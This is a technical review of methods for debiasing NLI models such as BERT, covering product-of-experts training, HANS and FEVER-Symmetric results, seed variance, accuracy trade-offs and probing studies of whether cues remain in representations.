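Scores on HANS depend heavily on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI data. On non-entailed HANS pairs whose sentences share words in a different order, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that swap subject and object, they ranged from 0% to 66%.

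According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the 100 models fall into two groups, one that uses some grammar and one that behaves as if word order didn't matter. The groups occupy separate low-loss regions of parameter space, called basins. The variation is therefore more than noise around a typical value, and an average over a few runs can depend mostly on how many happen to land in each basin.

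Mendelson and Belinkov reimplemented several debiasing methods and trained each model with five random seeds. On the same HANS pairs, ordinary BERT averaged 38.9% with a standard deviation of 18.8 points, and the product of experts with overlap features averaged 65.3% with a standard deviation of 4.8. The gain of 26 points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is much less certain. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a gain of 10 points on these pairs, from 48.9% to 59.2%. More than half of the difference between the two gains comes from the ordinary models, which scored 10 points lower in Mendelson and Belinkov's runs.

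Clark and colleagues, who averaged eight runs, suspected that the added complexity of an ensemble makes training less stable, but the evidence is mixed. On the pairs with reordered words, Mendelson and Belinkov found a much smaller standard deviation with the product than with ordinary training, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a larger one (8.0 points versus 5.7). Across all of HANS, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found less variation with the product (0.6 points versus 1.9).

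The reimplementation also allows a check on the other early results:

| Challenge set | Gain in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Gain in Mendelson and Belinkov |
|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI examples | +1.6 | +1.9 |
| Hard MNLI examples (matched) | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | +9.8 | +5.9 |

The SNLI result held up well. The FEVER-Symmetric gain shrank by about 40%, but it is still around three times the standard deviation between runs, so it is some of the better evidence for product-of-experts ensembles.

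Training time affects the baseline too. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) follows the usual practice of fine-tuning BERT on MNLI for three epochs, but notes that training for more than ten epochs significantly improves HANS scores in all its settings. Training an ordinary model for longer might therefore produce some of the gain from debiasing. Comparisons that give the debiased model more epochs than the ordinary one are especially hard to interpret.

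### Choosing settings on the test set

HANS has no development set, and MNLI examples can't show which settings work best when the bias is absent. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty for learned-mixin+H using the test sets, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. The plain product and reweighting have no such setting, so their scores are more trustworthy.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did not tune on the test set in their main experiments, but they also tried doing so for a fair comparison with learned-mixin+H. They tested five values of γ for debiased focal loss and kept the one with the best HANS score, which raised the result from 69.3% to 72.0%. Choosing among only five settings therefore added 2.7 points, compared with the 4.4 points their product of experts gained over ordinary training.

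Selection can also inflate scores on development data. MNLI limits how many models researchers can submit to its hidden test set, so Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues submitted only their best ordinary and debiased models. Debiasing improved accuracy on hard mismatched examples by 1.1 points on the test set, down from 1.7 on the development data.

The problem is worse on VQA-CP. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* points out that the dataset has no official validation set and almost all methods select models on the test set. The paper calls this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

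### Newer comparisons

*DBR* (2025) proposes a regularisation method for debiasing and compares it with eight earlier methods. On HANS, ordinary BERT scores 62.4%, the product of experts 68.5%, and the better version of the new method 68.6%. Six of the eight earlier methods score between 67.7% and 68.7%. Differences this small are well within the variation between runs, so the table doesn't show which of these methods is better, and it shows little progress on HANS since 2019.

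The comparison is also less controlled than it looks. The product's scores on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric are identical to those Utama and colleagues published in 2020 for bias-only models trained on small samples of the data. The ordinary BERT scores seem to come from at least two earlier papers, since some match those of Sanh and colleagues and another matches one from Utama and colleagues. The gains in such a table reflect differences in code, hyperparameters and seeds as well as the effect of the method.

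In April 2026, Mathew reported that product-of-experts training on SNLI barely reduced accuracy, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of predictions that matched those of a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. But the method keeps the ordinary loss and divides it, for each example, by the hypothesis-only model's confidence raised to the power 1.5, so it isn't a product of experts.

This weighting has a serious weakness because it defines confidence as the highest probability given to any label, right or wrong. In the earlier example of 100 pairs with "not", the 80 contradictions and the 20 other pairs would all get the same low weight. Contradictions would still make up 80% of the total weight, so "not" would predict the label as well as before. Clark and colleagues' reweighting avoids this by using the probability of the correct label, which gives the 20 counterexamples more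 weight.

Mathew's figures also need caution. Of the two hypothesis-only accuracies mentioned earlier, 57.7% and 45.8%, the higher one can't be right if all the results come from the same test set. A model that is right on 89.1% of examples and one that is right on 57.7% must agree on at least 46.8%, but the reported agreement is 45.0%. According to the abstract, an ablation (a test that varies one part of a method) found 1.5 to be the best exponent, but the caption of the ablation figure describes it as simulated. The evaluation leaves out HANS and the hard SNLI examples but includes new tests of negation, overlap and similar phenomena. Gains on these tests were 1.6 to 3.3 points, but each category has only 200 to 500 examples, so a gain of that size amounts to fewer than 20 examples.

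### Better models and more data

*An Empirical Study* also measured the gains from changing the model or the training data instead of the loss. The models in the first four rows below trained on MNLI alone. The last row adds SNLI and a collection of converted datasets, as well as ANLI, whose annotators wrote examples to fool existing models.

| Model | HANS | Average of adversarial tests | Average of four general NLI datasets | Ordinary MNLI data |
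|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 63.8 | 72.4 | 58.0 | 83.5 |
| BERT large | 70.4 | 75.7 | 60.2 | 85.7 |
| RoBERTa base | 72.0 | 77.8 | 62.0 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa large | 80.0 | 81.5 | 66.1 | 89.9 |
| RoBERTa base, four training sets | 77.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 87.7 |

Replacing BERT base with RoBERTa base raised the HANS score by 8.2 points, compared with 7.2 for the product with overlap features. It also raised the average on general datasets by 4.0 points, while the product lowered it by 1.4. A better pre-trained network was therefore the more effective way to make an NLI model more robust in general, though it wouldn't help if the training data lacked the counterexamples needed to separate a cue from the task.

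## Why does debiasing cost ordinary accuracy, and can the loss be avoided?

A model trained with the product of experts usually scores lower than an ordinary model on data that resemble its training data, for three reasons. First, the spurious cue helps on such data, and the debiased model relies on it less. Second, the main model learns little from bias-aligned examples, so it effectively has less training data. Third, the bias-only model may have learned part of the real task, which weakens the main model's training signal for that part. Any model that ignores the cue loses accuracy for the first reason, but the other two losses are side effects of the training method, so a better method could reduce them.

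### The cue helps on ordinary data

Clark and colleagues' experiment with planted tokens shows roughly how large the unavoidable loss can be. On data where the token still matched the correct label 80% of the time, a model that had learned to use it scored 7.6 points higher than one trained with random tokens, so even perfect debiasing would lower accuracy by about that much. The corresponding loss for natural cues is unknown because nobody can build a copy of MNLI without them.

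*Mind the Trade-off* reports that when BERT was debiased against word overlap, most of the accuracy it lost on ordinary MNLI data was on the biased examples. Multiplying the bias-only model's predictions back in at test time restored ordinary BERT's accuracy, but also its poor HANS score. So the main model lacked something the bias-only model could supply, and had probably not become worse at the task in general. This test can't show how much of what it lacked was a spurious cue and how much was useful information.

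### Less to learn from

When the bias-only model is right and nearly certain, the gradient almost vanishes, so the main model learns little from that example. The share of examples affected varies by dataset. According to *Mind the Trade-off*, a bias-only model with overlap features gives the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 12% of MNLI's training examples, but on 53% of the Quora question pairs. On Quora, product-of-experts training lowered accuracy on ordinary duplicates from 88.4% to 80.8% and raised accuracy on non-duplicates by one point.

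Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, argue that much of this loss is unnecessary. On MNLI and FEVER, they found that the bias-only model failed to predict the main model's behaviour on a third to a half of the examples, and that the two models relied on clearly different parts of the input. They reason that down-weighting an example wastes training data if the main model isn't using the cue on it.

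However, this argument is incomplete, because the product removes the incentive to learn a cue by shrinking the gradients from all the examples that support it, including those the main model could solve another way. Restoring the full gradients for some of these examples also restores the incentive to learn the cue.

### Real information in the bias-only model

He and colleagues compared three bias-only models, which shows how much the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on what the bias-only model can learn. The first was given only the hypothesis. The second used handcrafted features, such as the words the two sentences share, the presence of "not" and the difference in length. The third was a bag-of-words model, which adds up the word vectors of each sentence and so uses all the words but ignores their order.

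They also used three main models. DA (Decomposable Attention) compares the words of the two sentences without using word order, ESIM is a recurrent network that reads the words in sequence, and BERT is a pre-trained model. The table gives accuracy on SNLI.

| Bias-only model | Its own accuracy | BERT | ESIM | DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.8 | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| Hypothesis only | 61.8 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 83.9 |
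| Handcrafted features | 76.7 | 86.5 | 79.2 | 75.0 |
| Bag of words | 81.2 | 84.7 | 62.3 | 62.6 |

The loss grows with the accuracy of the bias-only model. The bag-of-words model is only four points less accurate than ordinary DA, so it leaves DA little to add. He et al. attribute DA's collapse to the fact that it is essentially a bag-of-words model itself. But ESIM, which does use word order, lost even more (25.7 points, compared with 22.7 for DA). Evidently the main model must be able to learn something useful from word order, not just have access to it, and BERT's pre-training presumably makes that easier.

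Losing the cue can't easily explain all of the drop in accuracy. On a stress test that appends phrases such as "true is true" to MNLI examples to reduce their word overlap, DA trained against the bag-of-words model did worse than ordinary DA on all three labels. Its F1 score on contradictions, for example, fell from 60.5 to 41.7. If DA had only stopped relying on overlap, it should have done better on this test.

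### What the lost accuracy buys

The HANS scores come from models trained on MNLI, where BERT lost less accuracy than on SNLI. The next table gives F1 for each of the two HANS labels, averaged over the three word-overlap rules. A model that always answers "entailment" gets 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment, and one that always answers "non-entailment" gets the reverse. "Deletion", a simpler method that He and colleagues used for comparison, removes every training example that the bias-only model gets right, then trains normally on the rest.

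| Main model and training | Ordinary MNLI data | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.5 | 67.3 | 6.7 |
| BERT, product, hypothesis only | 84.3 | 75.5 | 48.1 |
| BERT, product, bag of words | 82.1 | 73.6 | 48.3 |
| BERT, product, handcrafted features | 81.7 | 74.8 | 57.7 |
| BERT, deletion, hypothesis only | 65.5 | 69.3 | 51.6 |
| BERT, deletion, bag of words | 54.9 | 16.2 | 65.3 |
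| BERT, deletion, handcrafted features | 51.7 | 7.9 | 66.5 |
| DA, ordinary | 72.2 | 66.6 | 0.4 |
| DA, product, bag of words | 56.3 | 65.5 | 8.6 |
| DA, product, handcrafted features | 58.8 | 59.3 | 40.1 |

Losing more ordinary accuracy doesn't reliably make a model more robust. Debiasing BERT with the bag-of-words model lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.4 points, and with the hypothesis-only model by 0.2, yet the HANS scores are almost the same. The handcrafted features lowered ordinary accuracy slightly more than the bag of words did but led to better results on non-entailment, probably because they describe the overlap that HANS tests. For DA, the bag of words lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points and raised non-entailment accuracy by only eight.

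The strong result with the hypothesis-only model is odd because that model can't detect overlap, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found no gain on HANS when they used a hypothesis-only model. Longer training may partly explain the result, since the debiased BERT models trained for twice as many epochs as the ordinary one.

Deleting the training examples that a bag-of-words model gets right fails badly, mainly because it teaches the main model the cues in reverse. In the examples that remain, the words suggest the wrong label. Lack of data isn't the main reason, because many examples should remain. The bag-of-words model gets 66.1% of MNLI examples right, so deletion should leave roughly 130,000 of the 392,702 training examples. BERT trained on these scored 54.9%, whereas Utama and colleagues' BERT models got 61% to 65% from 2,000 randomly chosen examples. On HANS, BERT trained after deletion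 predicts "non-entailment" nearly every time. On SNLI, ESIM fell to 22.2% after deletion with the bag of words, well below random guessing. The product avoids most of this damage because it reweights the examples, keeping both those that support a cue and those that contradict it.

### When the bias covers every example

He and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate the causes of the accuracy loss. They put a label's name before each SNLI hypothesis, a cue that couldn't help on the test data. They gave the bias-only model the whole hypothesis, to imitate a researcher who knows roughly where the bias is but not what it is. The cheating rate is the probability that the planted label was the true one in training. As it rose, the debiased models lost at most about 5% accuracy, far less than the ordinary models.

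Two things needed explaining: why the debiased models still lost some accuracy at high rates, and why they started slightly below ordinary models at low ones. He and colleagues compared them with an ideal case, in which the bias-only model is certain about every planted label and gives equal probabilities on all other examples. The planted examples then have no gradient and the others have their ordinary gradient, which is the same as deleting the planted examples. (No real model could do this from the label's name alone, because it can't tell which names are random.)

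A model trained this way did better than one trained ordinarily, but its accuracy also fell at high cheating rates. This decline is due to a shortage of data, since only about 55,000 of the 549,367 training examples remain at a 90% cheating rate. The models debiased with the hypothesis-only model scored lower than the ideal case throughout. He and colleagues attribute this to genuine information that the hypothesis-only model captured and the main model couldn't fully learn. Some of the gap may also come from SNLI's natural hypothesis cues, since training with the product discourages the main model from using them even though they still help on the SNLI test set.

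At a cheating rate of 100%, the bias-only model can predict every label correctly with complete certainty, so the main model receives no gradient and learns nothing. An ordinary model learns to rely on the planted label instead, and both models perform at chance at test time. Avoiding this requires more information, such as newly collected data or examples edited so that the planted label is wrong.

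### Lower confidence instead of less training

Confidence regularisation, the method proposed in *Mind the Trade-off*, tries to keep biased examples useful. It uses distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's probabilities:

1. Train a teacher with the same architecture as the main model, using the ordinary loss, and store its probabilities t_k for every training example.
2. Train a bias-only model and take b_y, the probability it gives to the correct label.
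3. Raise each t_k to the power 1 − b_y and rescale so that the results sum to one.
4. Train the main model to reproduce these softened probabilities.

If b_y is close to 0, the teacher's probabilities hardly change, and if it is close to 1, they become nearly equal. Suppose a contradiction contains "not" and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 80%. If the teacher gives contradiction 90% and each other label 5%, the main model's targets are 47% for contradiction and 26% for each other label. The main model still learns that contradiction is the best answer, but with much less certainty.

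Suppose the teacher assigns 90% probability to the correct label on each of the 100 pairs with "not" from the earlier example. The targets then average 39% for contradiction and about 30% for each of the other labels, whereas the actual labels are 80% contradiction and 10% each of the others. The cue becomes much less useful, but it still weakly predicts contradiction. This helps to explain why the method loses less ordinary accuracy than the product, which aims to make the cue entirely uninformative.

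The table gives accuracy on each challenge set, with accuracy on ordinary data in brackets. All the models are BERT, and the accuracies are averaged over five runs. The Quora rows compare accuracy on each PAWS label with accuracy on the same label in the ordinary Quora data.

| Training data and challenge set | Ordinary training | Product | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, HANS | 61.1 (84.3) | 69.2 (82.8) | 69.1 (84.3) |
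| MNLI, hard examples | 76.8 (84.3) | 79.8 (83.5) | 78.3 (84.6) |
| FEVER, FEVER-Symmetric version 1 | 57.9 (85.8) | 61.7 (83.3) | 60.5 (86.4) |
| Quora, PAWS duplicates | 96.9 (88.4) | 71.0 (80.8) | 91.0 (85.0) |
| Quora, PAWS non-duplicates | 9.8 (92.5) | 49.9 (93.5) | 19.8 (91.5) |

On HANS, confidence regularisation matches the product's gain without losing ordinary accuracy. On the hard MNLI examples, it gets only half of the product's gain. On Quora, it loses less ordinary accuracy than the product does, but still loses some, and it gives up most of the improvement. The bias-only model gets almost 80% of Quora's training examples right, so many of the softened targets are close to uniform and carry little information about the correct label.

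Part of the improvement comes from distillation itself, which without any softening raised the HANS score from 61.1% to 64.4% and ordinary accuracy to 84.6%. The full method's ordinary accuracy is therefore about 0.3 points lower than that of distillation alone. The full method also improves calibration. It lowers the average gap between confidence and accuracy on matched MNLI data from 9.0 to 5.4 points, while the product of experts lowers it to 7.7. However, it requires an extra training run for the teacher.

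### Comparing what the two models read

Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, take up the idea that down-weighting wastes examples the main model solves without the cue. For each training example, they compute how strongly every input token affects each model's prediction, by multiplying the token's vector by the gradient of the predicted label's score. The cosine similarity ρ between the two sets of token scores is close to 1 if both models rely on the same tokens. The loss is

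ρ\* · (product loss) + α(1 − ρ\*) · (ordinary loss), where ρ\* = ρ^(c_y^β).

Here c_y is the probability that the combined prediction gives the correct label, and α and β are settings chosen in advance. The exponent makes ρ\* lower for bias-aligned examples than for bias-conflicting ones. With ρ = 0.4 and β = 1, ρ\* is about 0.45 when c_y is 0.88, as in the earlier contradiction with "not", so more than half of the weight goes to the ordinary loss if α is 1. If the correct label is entailment and c_y is 0.02, ρ\* is 0.98 and the example keeps almost the full product loss.

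This restores some of the influence of bias-aligned examples, and with it some of the gradient towards learning the cue. In the 100 pairs with "not", an untrained model had a net push of +47 towards contradiction with the ordinary loss and 0 with the product. If ρ is 0.5 for every pair, α and β are 1, and ρ\* stays fixed while the gradient is computed, the net push is about +17. The method can do better than a fixed mixture of the two losses only if the similarities pick out the right examples.

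They seem to do so on MNLI, at least partly. The table gives averages over six runs, with the competing methods rerun from their published code. On MNLI all three debiased models use TinyBERT as the bias-only model.

| Training | Ordinary MNLI data | HANS | Ordinary FEVER data | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.5 |
| Product, TinyBERT | 81.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 | 62.7 |
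| Product with some ordinary loss, TinyBERT | 83.3 | 66.6 | 85.3 | 62.6 |
| Product with some ordinary loss, claim only | – | – | 86.1 | 65.2 |
| Attribution similarity | 82.8 | 68.1 | 85.5 | 67.0 |

On MNLI, the attribution method gains as much on HANS as the plain product and loses 1.9 points of ordinary accuracy, about half as much as the plain product loses. On FEVER, where it uses a claim-only model, it loses no ordinary accuracy. The similarities aren't responsible for this, since the same mixture of training losses without them scores slightly higher on ordinary data. The similarities add 1.8 points on FEVER-Symmetric, but this could be chance, as scores varied by about two points between runs.

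FEVER is also a poor dataset for measuring this cost. Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024), in *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, point out that its training data contain supported, refuted and unverifiable claims in a ratio of about 2:1:2, while its ordinary development data contain equal numbers of supported and refuted claims and no unverifiable ones. They tested two methods that correct only for label frequency, without modelling any cue. These raised BERT's accuracy from 86.7% to 89.3% and 88.5% on the development data, and from 58.5% to 62.1% and 61.3% on FEVER-Symmetric. Any method that makes a model treat supported and refuted claims more equally can benefit in the same way. The improvements on ordinary FEVER data with confidence regularisation, and those reported for *DBR*, may therefore be partly due to label balance.

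### Leaving the choice until test time

The remaining remedy, from Honda and colleagues, is to keep the cues in the model and decide at test time how much to rely on them, instead of training one model to do well on both kinds of data. They replace BERT's last layer with 5 to 15 small classifiers, called experts, and a router that assigns each expert a weight for each input. The prediction is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, so this is a mixture of experts rather than a product. A training penalty discourages the router from giving different inputs the same weights, to encourage the experts to specialise in different features.

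The router's weights stay in use for ordinary data. For data where the cues may mislead, either of two rules can replace them. Uniform weighting gives every expert the same weight. Argmin weighting, the more cautious rule, scores each label by the lowest probability any expert gives it, then predicts the label with the highest score.

Suppose one expert relies on word overlap and gives entailment, neutral and contradiction 90%, 8% and 2%, while another gives them 5%, 65% and 30%. The prediction is entailment whether the router favours the first expert or the two have equal weights. Argmin weighting uses the lowest probability for each label, here 5%, 8% and 2%, so the prediction is neutral. Entailment loses because the second expert gives it only 5%. But with only two labels, the rule always follows the most confident expert, which may well be the one that relies on the cue.

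| Test data | BERT | Mixture, router's weights | Uniform weighting | Argmin weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | 84.4 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| HANS | 55.2 | 59.4 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| Ordinary Quora | 91.5 | 91.4 | 89.1 | 83.8 |
| PAWS | 36.7 | 34.9 | 47.0 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary FEVER | 86.7 | 87.0 | 87.6 | 85.3 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 61.8 |

Argmin weighting lowers accuracy by 3.4 points on ordinary MNLI data and 7.6 on Quora. The product also loses ordinary accuracy, but the user can switch argmin weighting off. If someone could always tell which data had shifted, the MNLI model would score 84.4% on ordinary data and 67.2% on HANS. But with that knowledge, one could also keep an ordinary and a debiased BERT and switch between them. The mixture's advantages are that it needs only one network and that its settings don't depend on labelled examples of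 the shifted data.

The router may offer a way to detect the shift. Honda and colleagues compute the training penalty on new inputs without labels. It averaged 0.02 on ordinary MNLI data compared with 0.63 on HANS, and 0.003 on ordinary Quora data compared with 0.33 on PAWS. On FEVER, however, the penalty was higher on ordinary data (0.14) than on FEVER-Symmetric (0.08), so a rule that switches when the penalty is high would give the wrong result there.

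The penalty also can't detect a single misleading example, because it compares inputs within a batch. HANS is an easy case because all its sentences come from a few templates and share the same kind of overlap. In a stream where only a few inputs contain a misleading cue, the average might hardly change, and the model would keep using the router's weights for all of them.

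## If the predictions are less biased, has the bias left the representation?

Honda and colleagues keep the cues in the network on purpose, whereas product-of-experts training removes the incentive to use them. Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether this training also reduces the information about the cues in the main model's representation, using BERT models trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. The debiased models relied less on the cues in their predictions, yet a probe could usually read the cues from their representations more easily.

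### The probes

Each of the three probing tasks is a yes-or-no question about a pair of sentences:

- **Negation:** does the hypothesis (or the claim, in FEVER) contain one of 27 negative words, such as "no", "never", "empty" or a word ending in "n't"?
- **Overlap:** do all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, in any order?
- **Subsequence:** does the hypothesis appear in the premise as a sequence?

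Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT, froze it, and trained a linear probe on the vector that its last layer normally takes as input. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so it can't do much computation of its own. They balanced each dataset so that the answer was "yes" for half of the pairs.

### Why accuracy misleads

A probe can be accurate even when the representation doesn't organise the information in any useful way, because a probe with enough data can memorise the answers. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech from the lowest layer of ELMo, an older pre-trained network, and it was right 93.7% of the time. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising the tag for each word. Accuracy on this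 task was higher, at 96.3%.

Their alternative measures both the probe's final performance and the effort needed to reach it. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both use the same probe, a label to which it gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so confident correct predictions require few bits. The receiver doesn't have a trained probe at first, so the sender transmits the first batch of labels uncompressed. Both sides train a probe on that batch, use it to encode and decode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat. The total number of bits, called the online code length, estimates the minimum description length of the labels.

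In an invented example, 1,000 yes-or-no labels are sent, the first 100 at one bit each. If a probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If a probe on a second representation gives correct labels a probability of only 0.6 for the next 400 and 0.9 for the last 500, the total is 471 bits. Both probes end up equally good, but the first needed far fewer examples to learn the property from its representation.

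Compression is the code length without any learning divided by the online code length, which gives 4.2 and 2.1 here. A higher value means the property is easier to extract. In the ELMo experiment, code length distinguished the two tasks that accuracy had not, with 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones.

### What the probes found

The table gives the main MNLI results, averaged over five runs. The HANS columns show accuracy on non-entailed pairs only, where the cue points to the wrong answer. "Joint" means the bias-only model and the main model were trained together.

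| Model | Compression, overlap | Probe accuracy, overlap | HANS, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product, overlap features, joint | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Product, TinyBERT, frozen | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
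| Product, TinyBERT, joint | 4.2 | 92.0 | 73.1 | 4.3 | 27.2 |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT, joint | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |

Encoding an overlap label takes an average of 0.31 bits with the ordinary model, 0.25 with the first product model and 0.20 with the focal-loss model. For the product models, however, the largest drop in the table is from the pre-trained network to the ordinary fine-tuned one. Training on NLI makes overlap much easier to read from the representation even without debiasing, presumably because overlap helps to predict the NLI labels.

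Mendelson and Belinkov also trained models using debiased focal loss with γ set to 1, 2, 3 and 4. A higher γ makes the loss discount biased examples more strongly. Compression rose with γ for both overlap and subsequence. This comparison is useful because it holds the method fixed, whereas the models in the table differ in several ways.

Debiasing might make all linguistic information more extractable. To check, Mendelson and Belinkov probed the MNLI models for nine other properties, including verb tense, subject number and parse tree depth. Average compression for tense was 2.52 in the debiased models and 2.38 after ordinary fine-tuning. For subject number, it was 1.96 and 1.83. They describe these differences as very subtle and generally within the variation between runs.

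All nine averages did go up, though, so a small general effect could account for some of the weaker results. The product with a hypothesis-only model raised compression for negation on MNLI by 7%, about as much as the average rise for the number of the subject. The 25% rise for overlap is harder to explain this way.

### How strong is the evidence?

The original claim is that a cue is easier to extract from debiased models than from ordinary ones, and from more robust models than from less robust ones. The table compares ordinary training with the jointly trained product, which uses a bias-only model for the known cue. Robustness is accuracy on the hard examples for the negation cue in NLI, on FEVER-Symmetric for FEVER, and on non-entailed HANS pairs for the other two cues. The last column gives the correlation between robustness and compression across all the debiased models, with the number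 of models in brackets.

| Cue and dataset | Compression, ordinary | Compression, product | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, product | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, SNLI | 3.48 | 5.23 | 80.5 | 82.4 | 0.757 (6) |
| Negation, MNLI | 2.42 | 2.60 | 76.7 | 77.4 | −0.257 (7) |
| Negation, FEVER | 2.97 | 3.00 | 56.0 | 61.9 | 0.289 (7) |
| Overlap, SNLI | 4.6 | 4.9 | 48.4 | 65.0 | 0.752 (7) |
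| Overlap, MNLI | 3.2 | 4.0 | 38.9 | 65.3 | 0.358 (8) |
| Subsequence, SNLI | 5.4 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 0.672 (7) |
| Subsequence, MNLI | 3.2 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 17.4 | 0.626 (8) |

Compression rises in every row, which supports the first part. But the rise is smaller than the standard deviation between runs for FEVER and for both overlap cues on SNLI. FEVER is the most informative case because the product raised accuracy there by six points with almost no change in compression.

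The second part has weaker support. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.71 for eight models, 0.75 for seven or 0.81 for six. None of the seven correlations does, although one comes very close and six are positive. There are also clear exceptions on SNLI, where confidence regularisation and one version of focal loss with TinyBERT improved accuracy on HANS while compression for overlap fell from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1. On MNLI, some models made negation more extractable without doing any better on the hard examples.

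A probe could partly succeed by detecting the predicted label rather than the overlap, because most pairs with high overlap are entailments. Mendelson and Belinkov repeated the analysis separately for each label and report the same trends, so this is an unlikely explanation for the main result. Probes in general can still have this problem. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) studies how much a probe relies on features of the main task instead of the property it is supposed to detect, and one of its test cases is negation in MNLI.

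A second group, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), repeated the measurements with the same kinds of probes in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, using TinyBERT as the bias-only model for every method. On MNLI, compression for overlap was 3.29 with ordinary training, 3.68 with either reweighting or the product, and 4.34 with confidence regularisation. All three methods also raised average compression for every cue tested on SNLI and FEVER, so the SNLI exception for confidence regularisation did not recur. For negation on MNLI, though, the product's increase was negligible (2.44 to 2.47).

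Their results fit the second part of the claim less well. Confidence regularisation produced the highest compression in all seven comparisons but the smallest gain on HANS of the three methods. A model can also become more robust without the cue becoming easier to read from its representation. Another method, proposed by Lyu and colleagues, lowered compression for overlap to 2.79 and raised accuracy on HANS from 61.2% to 68.3%.

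The pattern doesn't hold consistently for social biases. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed for the gender of people described in short biographies. In BERT base, more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) applied after pre-training raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63. In BERT large, retraining on text with altered gender words lowered it from 23.08 to 11.98. None of their methods uses a bias-only model, so these results can't confirm or refute the finding about product-of-experts training, but they do show that debiasing can raise or lower extractability.

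### Present is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that information is present in a representation, but the model's last layer may ignore it. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes probing as promising but methodologically limited. The 2020 study *Probing the Probing Paradigm* trained models on data in which a property such as tense either did or didn't matter for the task, and probes detected the property about equally well in both cases.

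To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the representation and measures how the predictions change. It found that high probing accuracy doesn't mean that the model uses the property. The test's reliability depends on how precisely the property is removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions hurt performance on the main task more than removing the property with the original technique did. More precise techniques did not have this problem.

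Researchers applying the test to debiased NLI models would need to check the direction in which predictions change, not just whether they change, to tell if a model follows a cue or has learned to predict against it. Both kinds of model use the cue equally, so removing it would change the predictions of both.

Recent work on other language models illustrates the gap between probes and mechanisms. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews as cues. They traced the names' effect to particular attention heads, the components that move information between words. These heads pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review, and switching them off reduced the effect.

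*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares such an intervention with a probe. It measured how much a distracting cue lowered a Qwen model's confidence on physics questions. Switching off four attention heads in one layer more than reversed the drop, and one head accounted for almost all of the effect. Adding the probe's direction was less effective. Even at twice its normal strength, it made only 37% of previously stable groups of questions sensitive to the cue. The probes for two kinds of cue also had nearly unrelated directions, although the same heads mattered for both. A probe can therefore detect a cue without identifying the main way the cue affects the answer.

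There is also evidence that extractability affects whether a model uses a cue. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text retrieval, describes extractability as a predictor of whether a model takes a shortcut. This is compatible with the debiasing results, because a model is likely to learn to use an easily extracted cue in ordinary training, but debiased training changes how much using that cue lowers the loss.

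### A possible mechanism

The experiments don't explain why debiasing would make a cue easier to read. The main model may have to detect the cue to offset it, but this is an inference from the losses, not an established result.

With an accurate bias-only model and independent evidence, the main model can work without the cue. But an overconfident bias-only model pushes the main model to predict against the cue, which requires it to encode whether the cue is present. Debiased focal loss with a high γ also rewards predictions against the cue, so compression should rise with γ, as it did.

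Confidence regularisation creates a similar need because its targets are less certain on biased examples. In the earlier example, the softened target for a contradiction containing "not" was 47%. With the same teacher and a bias-only model that gives every label equal probability, it would be 77%. The main model can match both targets only by distinguishing the two cases, which may be why this method had the highest compression in every comparison by Lyu and colleagues.

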